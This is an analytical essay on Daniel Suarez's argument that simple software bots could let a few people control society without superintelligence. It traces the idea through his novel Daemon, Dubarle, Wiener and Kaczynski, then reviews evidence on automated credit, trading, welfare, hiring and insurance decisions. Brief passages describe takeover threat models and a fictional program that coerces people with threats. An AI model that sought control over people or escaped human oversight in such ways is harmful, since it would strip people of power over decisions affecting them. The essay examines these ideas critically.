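# Could simple software bots let a few people control society? The argument without superintelligence

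## The argument, its terms and where it came from

Daniel Suarez, an American novelist who also designed software for large companies, argued in a 2008 talk that a few people could end up running a society through ordinary software. He argued that simple programs already handle many of a society's routine decisions, so the few people who direct those programs could gain control and leave everyone else with no power to decide anything that matters. Most warnings about artificial intelligence taking power concern machines cleverer than the people who build them, but this argument doesn't require such machines. Suarez gave the talk, *Daemon* (2008), in San Francisco on 8 August. It shared its title with his first novel and was part of a monthly series of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes thinking over very long periods.

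In the written summary that Long Now published, most of the programs Suarez called "bots" did routine tasks. One calculates the credit score that decides a mortgage application. Another answers calls to 411, the American directory-enquiries number, then finds the number and connects the call. On highways, bots collect tolls, read number plates and report drivers with outstanding violations. In city streets, they watch people through cameras, track mobile phones and detect Bluetooth signals from the devices people carry, so they can monitor people who aren't at a computer.

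He granted that bots are stupid, but replied that epidemiologists know a parasite does not need to be smart to be dangerous. The comparison supports the claim that dumb things can do great damage, since a parasite does harm by spreading and being hard for its host to get rid of, and neither depends on intelligence. But a parasite serves only itself, whereas businesses install bots because they are useful, and the summary concedes that bots do not evolve on their own, or not "yet". The comparison also gives no reason to expect that some particular people will end up in control.

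The summary's further claim, and the one that matters here, is that bots "make it possible for a few people to run humanity", while the rest can make no "decisions of any consequence" and only a small group understands how society works. In the worst case, nobody can control a bot any more, for instance because the only person who knew its password has died.

These exact phrases may not be Suarez's own. Rhizome's *Daemon* (2008), a notice of the event, lists it as lasting about an hour and a half, and the summary condenses it to a few hundred words. The summary also misspells Suarez's pseudonym and turns the FICO credit score into a "FICA score". Its authorship is uncertain too. Its opening paragraph, published on Long Now's blog as *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"* (2008), carries the byline of the forecaster Paul Saffo, but the link beneath it is to the rest of "Peter Schwartz's Summary". Schwartz,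 a futurist, was already an enthusiast for the novel. *What a Bunch of Bots Might Do* (2009) is a review by a technologist who read it on his recommendation. "Run humanity" may well be Saffo's phrase, or Schwartz's.

Interviews show that the substance of the argument, at least, is Suarez's own. Speaking in 2011 to Frank Rieger of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, in a conversation copied into P2P Foundation's *Daemon*, he said that narrow bots "already make life-changing decisions about and for large segments of the human population". He named high-frequency trading programs and credit-scoring formulas. As long as such systems make money, he said, they become institutions, tended by a "caste of high-tech priests" who are the only people who understand them. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez* he argued that the more efficient a system becomes, the fewer people it needs, and that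 needing fewer people "goes counter to democracy". He also said there that he opposed "unanswerable concentrations of power", whether in government, industry or religion. He did not say in either interview that these concentrations would merge into one.

### A reading from the following day

The writer Jonathan Stray published an account of the talk, *Weak AI Will Win*, the next day. He took Suarez to mean that humanity can lose control of its affairs well before anything on the internet becomes conscious, and he thought this had largely happened. He argued that there was too much data for people to handle, and that instant loan applications needed software with the lender's policies built in. Private property in London held an estimated 500,000 surveillance cameras in 2002, and Stray doubted that humans were watching the screens.

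Stray also explained why this can happen without anyone planning it. A programmer at a bank writes a small script, and people keep making it slightly more efficient because each improvement makes money. At Google's scale, even a fraction-of-a-percent gain from a pattern in people's clicks brings in millions of dollars. When thousands of firms do this, they produce more programs than any one person can follow, and no one can predict how the programs will interact. Stray doubted that the human-only internet Suarez proposed as a remedy would stay human-only, because the same incentive would exist on any new network.

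This is a plausible account of how people come to hand decisions over, but it no longer includes the ruling few. Stray worried about an "enormous system of stupid but autonomous agents", most of them privately run and hardly any investigated, and such a system might well have no ruler.

Two anonymous viewers who commented on Soob's *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2008), a post on a politics blog, reacted differently. One was excited by the idea of an organisation so automated that "very few actors" could administer it. The other found the warning flat, because Suarez seemed to believe in a golden age before bots when people were in charge of their society, which the commenter thought was "a hoot". Blog comments carry no authority, but this objection is sound. A claim that people are losing the power to decide needs a baseline for how much of that power they had before. If a borrower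 once waited on a bank manager's verdict and now waits on a score, the manager has lost a decision that the borrower never had. The argument therefore has to distinguish decisions made about people from decisions made by people, since software can take over nearly all of the first kind while leaving the second roughly unchanged.

### Bots, narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

From here on, a *bot* is a program that acts without a person approving each action. The definition is deliberately wide, as Suarez's usage was, and covers anything from a credit-scoring routine to an automated social media account. Whether something is a bot depends on what its owners let it do unsupervised and has little to do with how intelligent it is, so even a thermostat would count. *Narrow AI* is software that performs one kind of task and cannot apply that ability to others. The term here includes simple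 rule-based programs, though many computer scientists would not call them AI. *General AI* is a system that can do many kinds of intellectual task, whether or not it does them better than people. *Superintelligence* is machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence in nearly all fields.

The rival view is about superintelligence. Its best-known version came in 1993 from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that creating greater-than-human intelligence would bring a "singularity", a break in history beyond which ordinary prediction fails. In late 2008, a few months after Suarez's talk, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom". The worry had reached military publishing by 2015, when NDU Press, the imprint of the American National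 Defense University, published an article on what would follow if software agents rapidly outgrew their developers "and thus the rest of humanity".

In all these versions people lose control because something outthinks them. Suarez's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, so a sceptic cannot dismiss it by doubting that superintelligence will arrive. But it does depend on people to win and keep power, because a toll-collection program cannot work out how to do so, as a superintelligence in principle could. Like rulers before them, these people would have rivals, and their subordinates might not obey.

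Three examples illustrate the terms. A credit scorecard awards points for the facts on an application form, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. It is about as narrow as software gets. It is also a bot if the total decides the application without human review, but not if a loan officer reads the score and may overrule it. A trading program is also a narrow bot, because it buys and sells when prices meet conditions its owners have set, far too fast for anyone to approve each order. A botnet is a collection of hijacked computers, all running a small hidden program controlled by whoever infected them. Each copy of the program is simple, but thousands of machines together can send spam or knock a website offline by flooding it with requests.

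A language-model agent is harder to classify. It consists of a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, plus tools and permission to use them. The literary scholar Ted Underwood describes agents that make plans and take notes to remember people, though they sometimes fail to take the notes. These agents act unsupervised, so they are bots. But one model can draft a letter, write a program and argue a point of law, so by the definitions above it is general, or at least borderline. Underwood also observes that each agent depends on a human patron who pays for the computer, defines its policies and connects it to an account. Like the scorecard, then, the agent depends on *rule-setters*, the people who choose an automated system's rules, data and thresholds. Suarez's argument is more about them than about the software.

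### The program in the novel

*Daemon* shows what Suarez had in mind. He self-published the novel in 2006 as Leinad Zeraus, his first and last names spelled backwards. A trade edition followed in 2009 and a sequel, *Freedom™*, in 2010 (dates from SF Encyclopedia's *Suarez, Daniel*). In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and performs set operations when set events occur. In the novel, Matthew Sobol, a rich computer game designer dying of brain cancer, creates one that monitors the news for his obituary and starts when it appears.

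Suarez explained the mechanism to Rieger. The Daemon is essentially a "logic tree", a branching list of conditions and actions, spread over many computers so that no single failure can stop it. Its three initial goals are to infect corporate networks, attract human followers and manage what those followers do. It recruits through Sobol's popular online games, which contain hidden tests that identify players with the right skills and temperament. The program then gives a recruit a task, attaches a reward or a threat, and scans public news feeds for signs that the task is complete. If the task is to burn down a warehouse, the program moves to the next branch when enough reports mention the fire, without understanding what a warehouse or a fire is. The Daemon also threatens companies. In a recorded video, Sobol tells their officers that it now runs their computer systems and will wipe their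 data as soon as it detects a call to the authorities.

The novel illustrates how a program with no understanding could coordinate people who do understand, by paying or frightening them and checking the results from outside. It isn't evidence that such a scheme would work, because a novelist decides what works. Suarez told Rieger that he had written scenes in which the Daemon failed, or left a follower stranded in a "hopeless logic loop", but cut them because they got in the way of the story, even though they might have been accurate. The novel therefore can't show how often such a program would fail, which anyone would need to know before fearing it.

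The notice for a talk at Microsoft reports Suarez's declaration that all the technology in *Daemon* was accurate and in current use. *What a Bunch of Bots Might Do*, written from an insider's perspective, finds most of it reasonably credible, but not the scene near the end in which robot motorcycles storm a control complex, shooting. Even if every device is realistic, it remains doubtful whether hundreds of them would work together for years, unattended, against governments and companies trying to shut them down.

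The plot is also a poor match for the claim about rule by a few. Sobol's program depends on people, whom Suarez called its "eyes and ears". By the time it has millions of followers, they are issuing their own tasks, voting on one another's conduct and rewriting what Sobol left behind. The would-be rulers are the Daemon's opponents. In the sequel, a circle of intelligence officials and security contractors plots to capture the Daemon and restore its own grip on the world's finances, according to a review by the political theorist Kevin Carson that the P2P Foundation page reproduces. One character compares the modern elite soldier to the armoured knight, who could defeat almost any number of peasants, and argues that feudalism returns when small forces can overwhelm whole populations. The conspirators lose. Suarez told Time that he had wanted readers to see the Daemon as a villain at first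 and then to wonder whether worse villains were already at work, and he declined to recommend any of it.

### Earlier versions of the fear

The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* printed an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, about *Cybernetics*, the book on control and communication that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published that October. In *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the article, Mathieu Triclot (2010) notes that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and certainly none in France. Dubarle nevertheless identified a new class of machines that gathered and processed information. His examples, all of which would now be called narrow AI, were reading devices for the blind, machines to sort documents, predictors for anti-aircraft guns, machines to run services such as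 banking, and chess players.

From there he imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would combine figures on production and markets with the average psychology of human beings, then use the new field of game theory to compute how a situation would probably develop and what the state should do. The state would become the best-informed player in every game and the only coordinator of them all. It could then offer any other player a choice between ruin and cooperation with the plan, without needing violence.

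But Dubarle thought prediction was unstable because people change the rules of the game as they play, in response to their results. He thought stability was guaranteed only if the mass of players were either ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit or willing to hand their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges. Within two years, he saw less urgency. Triclot reports that in the review *Esprit* in September 1950, Dubarle judged that the means for a scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

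Wiener quoted the article at length in a later book for general readers. He feared that such machines, "though helpless by themselves", might help one person or a block of people increase their control over everyone else. The governing machine did not frighten him as a power in its own right, because it was "far too crude and imperfect". He also warned that leaders might do without the machine and govern by political techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He believed something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War. He thought people were protected because a machine could not yet take account of the vast range of probability in human life.

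Of the earlier statements, Wiener's is the closest to Suarez's. In both, machines that are weak themselves could make their users powerful. But Dubarle and Wiener had in mind a single system run by a state, so the question of who would control it hardly arose. Suarez's bots belong to thousands of banks, shops, police forces and criminals, and bringing them under single control would take a further step.

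The argument's other source is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and it disturbed him before he turned the page and learned who had written it. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

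Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines which "can do all things better than human beings can do them", and he describes two possible outcomes. The first is that people may let the machines make all their own decisions. People could drift into this without choosing it, accepting one machine-made decision after another because the results are better, until the system is too complex for human minds and switching it off would amount to suicide. The second is that humans may keep control of the machines, in which case the average man will control his car and his personal computer, and a "tiny elite" will control the large systems. Kaczynski says control is already divided this way, but he expects two differences. The elite will have better techniques for controlling the masses, and the masses will be superfluous because nobody will need human work.

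Kaczynski's prediction resembles Suarez's, but it depends largely on its opening supposition that machines do all the work better than people can. In that case an elite loses nothing when people refuse to work, so a strike cannot threaten it. Suarez drops the supposition, which makes his argument far easier to believe about the present but removes Kaczynski's reason for thinking the many powerless. A society run on scorecards and toll cameras still needs many people, including those who repair the cameras.

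Joy himself feared technologies that copy themselves. He expected them to put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, which is nearly the opposite of the stable elite in the passage. He asked Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Long Now, for a second opinion, and Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

### Five premises and a conclusion

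The argument that narrow software could let a few people rule needs five premises. Three appear in Long Now's summary of Suarez's talk, and the other two are unstated.

1. *Delegation* (stated). Narrow software makes or carries out the decisions that society runs on.
2. *Concentration* (stated). The few people who set that software's rules decide the outcomes.
3. *Unity* (unstated). Those few are one group, or can become one.
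4. *Exclusion* (stated). Everyone else can neither make the decisions, nor contest them, nor leave for somewhere the decisions do not reach.
5. *Independence* (unstated). The group can hold its position without the willing help of the many.

Conclusion: a few people could run society, and everyone else would lose the power to decide anything that matters, with no superintelligence involved.

The argument needs unity as well as delegation and concentration. If ten people set the rules for each of a hundred automated systems, for lending, policing, hiring and so on, then delegation and concentration are both true. But the result is a thousand people with different employers and different aims, many of them in competition. They are an elite, perhaps an objectionable one, but they do not run society as a government or a junta does. Exclusion is a separate requirement, because the rule-setters'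 power is limited where a refused borrower can go to another bank or a court can strike down a rule. Without independence, the arrangement lasts only as long as technicians, police officers and taxpayers cooperate.

Suarez later came close to supplying the independence premise himself, though only for war. His June 2013 TED talk, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot* (Suarez, 2013), dealt with autonomous weapons. In the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, he says that as armies grew, leaders had to rely on more of their people and so began to share power with them, which led to representative government. He warns that weapons needing very few operators could put power back into "very few hands" and reverse a five-century trend. This at least offers a mechanism, in which rulers share power with the people they need and automation reduces that need, but it covers only soldiers.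 The 2008 talk does not address the much larger question of whether narrow software can replace enough of everyone else.

The conclusion is about what could happen, so showing that a premise is false today does not refute it. Suarez was warning about where things would lead if "left unchecked", in the summary's words. A critic has to show that the five premises are unlikely ever to be true together, and a defender has to show the opposite. More examples of delegation are not enough for that, because delegation is only one of the premises. It is also the easiest to illustrate, and Suarez spent most of his examples on it. An argument that needs five premises to be true together is weaker than it feels. If each had a 70% chance of coming true, and they were independent, all five would hold about one time in six. They are not independent, since a united group would find it easier to shut off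 people's exits, so the real probability could be a good deal higher. It could also be lower, if some premises make others less likely.

### Rule by a few, or by nobody

A bot that nobody controls is a different outcome from rule by a few people, and in one respect the opposite, though the summary treats it as the worst case of the same trend. A few people can rule through software only if it reliably does what they want for a long time. If nobody controls the bot, the people who set its rules don't either, so it doesn't concentrate power in their hands. Kaczynski distinguished between machines making the decisions and an elite making them. The novel combines the two, since the man who chose the Daemon's goals is dead before it acts, and at first no living person commands it. Stray's essay is almost entirely about the absence of control.

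Rule by a few people through software and software that no one commands are different outcomes, and evidence for one can count against the other. A trading program that ruins its own firm in an afternoon supports Stray's fear, but counts against the idea that owners of such programs could govern through them. A police database that works exactly as its designers intended does the opposite. Some findings are relevant to both, such as evidence that ordinary people cannot find out why a system refused them. People living under a ruling group can petition, bargain with or overthrow it. Under software that no one commands, there may be nobody to overthrow, and switching the system off could mean going without whatever it supplied.

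## Which decisions narrow software already makes

The delegation premise is that narrow software makes or carries out the decisions society depends on. It covers both a bank manager who glances at a score before deciding and a trading firm whose program buys shares faster than anyone at the firm could react. One way to test the premise is to ask what a person still has to do before a decision takes effect.

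### Advice, default and execution

Software can take part in a decision at three levels. At the *advice* level, it produces a score, ranking or recommendation, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. At the *default* level, its answer takes effect unless somebody steps in. At the *execution* level, it decides and acts, so people can only undo the result or change the rules for next time.

An organisation's description of its own process isn't enough to establish how much the software decides. A reviewer with hundreds of cases to clear in a morning may officially treat the software's output as advice but in practice approve whatever it proposes. European data-protection law gives people special rights over decisions made "solely" by automated means, so firms have a reason to keep a person nominally in charge. How often reviewers overrule the software is a useful clue, though a low rate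 may mean only that the software is usually right. The time they spend on each case and the consequences they face for disagreeing are better evidence.

One of the few counts that separate these degrees of automation comes from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports how 118 firms used AI. Some automated decision-making was involved in 55% of the reported uses. The firms classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the software could make a range of decisions but people oversaw critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. By the firms' own account, then, most of their AI advised people or worked under their supervision.

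### How a credit score decides a loan

A mortgage applicant's credit score and the loan are separate decisions, and people make choices in both. Long Now's summary of Suarez's talk treats them as one decision in its first example.

To build a score, a lender takes a large set of past loans, labels each one good or bad, and fits a statistical model that estimates the odds of repayment from facts about the borrower. The labels are a matter of judgement. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, counted a loan as good if the borrower never fell more than 30 days behind over at least 18 months. They counted it as bad if the borrower fell 60 days behind in the first 18 months or the lender wrote the loan off. A loan that fell 45 days behind but no further, and was never written off, was neither.

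The traditional model is logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact on the application to estimate the natural logarithm of the odds. The online textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* explains its survival by the fact that a scorecard is easy to audit, easy to explain to a refused applicant and cheap to run at ten thousand requests a second. A scaling formula then turns the result into a familiar three-digit number:

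score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

The lender chooses how many points double the odds and which score stands for which odds. Suppose 20 points double the odds and a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1, or thirty borrowers who repay for each one who doesn't. The factor is then 20/ln 2, about 28.9, and the offset is about 502, which is 600 minus the factor times ln 30.

| Score | Odds of repayment | Expected defaults per 1,000 loans |
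|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 63 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 32 |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 16 |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 8 |

If the lender approves everyone who scores 600 or more and then raises the cutoff to 620, it refuses everyone from 600 to 619, even though neither the model nor any applicant's score has changed. At 610 the odds of repayment are about 42 to 1, so about 977 of every 1,000 people refused with that score would have repaid.

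The lender may still have good reason to refuse them. If a default costs it $10,000 and a good loan earns it $200, it breaks even at 50 good loans to 1 default, a score of about 615. If a good loan earns $400, it breaks even at 25 to 1, a score of about 595. The software estimates the odds, but it doesn't determine how much profit the lender should want or how many good borrowers to turn away to get it.

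The same credit score can also mean very different levels of risk on different scales. In Experian's *Constant Dollars at Risk*, a score of 608 to 631 on VantageScore 3, an older version of a competitor to the FICO score, corresponds to 7.9 good accounts for each bad one. In the data that Sinay and colleagues used, a credit-bureau score of about 650 corresponded to only 4.7 good accounts for each bad one. These figures come from different borrowers and different definitions of a bad loan, so they don't show that one score is better. But a borrower who knows only that the cutoff is 620 knows very little about the risk a lender is refusing.

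### Who chose 620

A credit score of 620 became the most important cutoff in American mortgages. Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011) traces it to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The companies' research in the 1990s found that borrowers scoring 620 or less were a very small share of borrowers but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders asking for a basic review of applicants above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae set out similar tiers in 1997. Lenders had agreed by contract to follow the guidelines, and could lose their largest customers if they didn't.

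The two companies also wrote the cutoffs into their underwriting programs, Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector, which most lenders came to use. The programs estimated risk as a smooth function of the score, then applied separate rules that flagged anyone below 620. An applicant with 619 was therefore much more likely to need a manual review than a nearly identical applicant with 620. Bubb and Kaufman found the effect in loan records, where the number of loans jumped at 620 and again at 660. The share of loans sold to investors didn't jump at those scores, which counts against the rival explanation that investors' preferences created the cutoffs.

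But the programs couldn't recommend rejection. "Approve" usually ended the process, while "refer" sent the file to an underwriter, who might ask about irregular income or savings, or meet the applicant, before deciding. Long Now's summary is roughly right about applicants who got loans but wrong about many who didn't, because a person turned them down.

Bubb and Kaufman offer a simple model of why lenders divide the work this way. Suppose a manual review costs *c*, as a share of the loan, and exposes a would-be defaulter with probability *s*. If a defaulter repays nothing, the review is worth its cost only when the applicant's chance of default exceeds *c/s*. A review that costs 0.5% of the loan and catches a quarter of would-be defaulters is worth doing only above a 2% risk. Below that, it is cheaper to let the software approve the loan and accept occasional losses. Higher wages for underwriters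 would raise this threshold, so lenders could delegate more decisions to software even if the software didn't improve.

For years neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac set a minimum credit score, but from 2008 Fannie Mae did, with exceptions for some loans that people underwrote by hand. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the 620 minimum for new files in Desktop Underwriter from 16 November 2025. Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). Desktop Underwriter still applies a cutoff, which Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) call a "minimum credit risk standard" and which the program works out from its own assessment. Fannie Mae publishes the factors in that assessment, but the notes give no number that applicants could compare with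 their own.

Such choices affect many loans, because the two companies together buy more than a third of all American mortgages (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026). Lenders also ran the companies' software on loans they meant to keep or sell elsewhere. Pew reports that federal policymakers tightened lending standards considerably after the 2007–09 recession. Officials and executives decide to move the cutoff, and the software then applies the new rule to the next applicant.

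### Trading, benefits, jobs and medical claims

People delegate the most to software in securities trading. Programs that execute trades choose when to send an order, to which exchange, at what price and in what size, and then send it. The trading is too fast for anyone to approve each order. People choose the strategies, the capital at stake and the limits that should stop a program when it goes wrong. Often they also make the investment decision. For example, a pension fund manager decides to buy a million shares, and a program splits the purchase into thousands of small orders.

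Estimates of how much trading is automated depend heavily on the definition. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (European Securities and Markets Authority, 2014) measured the same set of shares in two ways. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value traded. Counting every firm that placed and cancelled orders very quickly, including investment banks, raised the figure to 43%. Both figures are old and exclude the slower programs that split up orders for funds, so they are better read as a minimum for automated trading in general.

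In welfare and tax, software often decides the simple cases. American states must periodically check whether people still qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A state can renew someone's cover using data it already holds, such as wage records, without contacting them for information. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found in its *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker* (2024) that states made 61% of renewals this way during the nationwide review that followed the pandemic. The figure covers tens of millions of people and relies on the states' own reports, but it somewhat overstates automation because caseworkers in some states still do part of the matching. Tax agencies also use software to compare returns with what employers and banks have reported, and send notices when the figures disagree. Legislatures set the entitlements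 and tax rates, and officials handle disputed or unusual cases. Automatic decisions can also cause harm, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by averaging people's annual incomes.

Government software can also make many decisions that nobody notices. The US Department of Homeland Security used a program called ATLAS to scan more than 16.5 million records of naturalised citizens, and it flagged about 124,000 for immigration officers to examine for possible fraud or security concerns. Formally, the software only advised the officers, who decided what to do about the people it flagged, but it also excluded more than 99% of the records from their review. The people excluded presumably welcomed this, but a program that selected badly would miss real cases without anyone finding out.

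Hiring software tends to work the opposite way from mortgage software, rejecting people automatically and leaving managers to interview the rest and choose whom to hire. Employers set filters in the systems that store applications, and a recruiter may never see the candidates who fail them. Fuller and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Workers: Untapped Talent*, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Nearly half of the companies filtered out applicants with a gap of more than six months in their employment history. A program needs no intelligence to apply such a simple rule, which can exclude a parent returning to work. The survey shows how common the filter is, but not how many people lost a job they would otherwise have got.

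Software may also assign workers' shifts, time their tasks and rate their performance. For the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, Milanez and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries about such tools. They found that 90% of American firms used at least one, compared with an average of 79% of firms in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey is good international evidence of how widely firms use these tools, but weaker evidence of delegation, because the totals include firms whose software only records hours as well as firms whose software gives workers instructions.

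Health insurers use software to check each claim against the patient's cover and the codes for the diagnosis and treatment. It can pay a routine claim without anyone looking at it. Insurers generally say that a doctor or nurse decides whether to refuse a claim as medically unnecessary, but that review can be cursory. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that the insurer's system flagged treatments that didn't match its list for the diagnosis and sent them to doctors to reject in batches. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures. Nobody can consider a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the software was in effect refusing the claims,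 even though doctors formally made the decisions.

These figures came from one company's internal records, so we can't assume that all insurers work this way. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of American state insurance regulators, found in a 2025 survey that 84% of 93 health insurers used AI or machine learning in some way. That figure covers many insurers, but it doesn't measure how many claims software refused or how many of those refusals a doctor seriously examined.

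### Is most of this automation shallow?

A sceptic can accept these examples and still think the premise is exaggerated. Underwriters take over referred files, managers ignore rankings they dislike, and many firms use no AI. Just over 21% of American businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to the latest estimate from the Census Bureau's regular survey, which TechInformed reported from a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) had put the share between 17% and 20% from December to early May.

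Large firms are more likely to use AI, so estimates of its use are higher when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share of firms using AI at 18%, or 32% when weighted this way. The wording of the question matters at least as much. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Shortly before the change took effect in the published figures, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* gave an employment-weighted estimate of 11%. Much of the difference between 11% and 32% presumably comes from the new question, so it doesn't show that AI use suddenly tripled.

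Other surveys find much higher use, but it is often light. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026) describes a survey of company executives by an international team of economists, which found that 78% of American firms used some AI. Across the four countries in the study, executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 89% of firms saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a US Chamber of Commerce Foundation survey in which only 6% of American small-business workers who use AI said they automate workflows with minimal human involvement. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme use AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

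Newer systems have not greatly changed this. The Bank of England repeated its survey in 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents. Most of the agents recommended actions for people to take, and only 2% of respondents had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and questions had changed since 2024, and that the detailed findings rest on 105 firms. Still, firms' caution about handing over important decisions is consistent with the earlier survey.

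Suarez's argument covers far more than AI as these surveys define it, though the sceptic is right about AI in that sense. A bank could truthfully report that it lets no AI agent execute a trade while its conventional trading programs execute thousands a second. Freddie Mac's cutoff went into software in the 1990s, long before most businesses had reason to call a program AI. The line between AI and other software is unclear even to specialists. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, some firms listed generalised linear models among their AI uses. Logistic regression is one of these models, so one lender may count its scorecard as AI and another may not. The OECD's 90% for American firms is compatible with the Census Bureau's 18% because the OECD asked about software that does part of a manager's job, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent.

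This reply supports the claim that automation is widespread but somewhat weakens the claim that it matters. If every payroll program and toll gate counts, nearly all firms delegate something to software, but most of it is trivial. Firms in the 2024 Bank of England survey rated only 16% of their AI uses as highly material to the business. No comparable rating exists for older software, and counting firms doesn't show how much their software matters, because a single mortgage program may affect more lives than the chatbots of ten thousand small businesses.

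The premise is strongest for decisions that are numerous, similar and easy to check against a rule. Software already approves mortgages, renews benefits, filters job applications, pays medical claims and trades shares on a scale that people couldn't match, often by acting by default or carrying out decisions already made. The evidence is much thinner for decisions that set a society's direction. Software may supply forecasts for a budget, a change in interest rates or a war, but ministers, central bankers and generals still decide. The claim that software carries out decisions is therefore well supported, but it makes them mainly in individual cases, under rules that somebody else chose. That is enough for Suarez's argument, because the people he feared would rule by choosing the rules, and they would have no reason to hand that choice to a bot.

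## How automation moves decisions from many officials to a few designers

If power lies in choosing the rules that software applies, it matters how many people choose them. The concentration premise is that only a few people do, and that their choices decide the outcomes. Public agencies are a good test of this premise because they once employed many officials to judge individual cases and have since handed much of that work to computers.

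### From the counter to the computer system

Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe the change in three stages in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as their main examples.

In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials deal directly with the people whose cases they decide. They have *discretion*, the freedom to judge a case rather than apply a fixed rule. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that these officials' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Dutch student grants once worked this way. Officials decided whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department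 saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, since a program that prints decisions needs a fixed list of decisions to print. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, an arrangement Bovens and Zouridis call a *screen-level bureaucracy*. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail. Clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had judged students' applications, and a person considered a case only if the student objected.

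In a *system-level bureaucracy*, even the clerks begin to disappear. Students enter their own details, and the computer retrieves their parents' income from the tax authority. The remaining staff design and maintain the system, manage the process, or answer questions and complaints. Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could later take the circumstances into account. Cameras and a central collection agency then replaced most of those judgements with a fixed fine. A new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing a fine when the driver proved that a road sign was missing.

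Discretion remains in the third stage because somebody still has to turn a statute into a program, decide what its vague terms mean and choose which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts now make these choices, and so make policy just as the old officials did. In the student-grant system, for example, an administrative court later rejected the way designers had translated the rules on travel expenses. An official who misread the same rule would have affected only the students whose cases he or she handled.

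The theory covers only large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under laws with an if-then structure. It leaves open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. A later review by Aurélien Buffat, published in 2015, found mixed evidence on front-line staff. In some agencies they lost discretion to software, but in others they used the software as one more resource and kept much of their freedom. The software's results also depend on what people enter, so a welfare officer who decides whether to record two people as a couple may settle the case before the program runs.

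### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme is unusually well documented, because a royal commission heard 115 witnesses and published a report of more than 990 pages in July 2023. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services had for years compared the earnings that people on benefits declared with those that employers reported to the tax office. Staff picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest and most suspicious discrepancies and investigated them, rather than treating a mismatch as proof of a debt. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payments.

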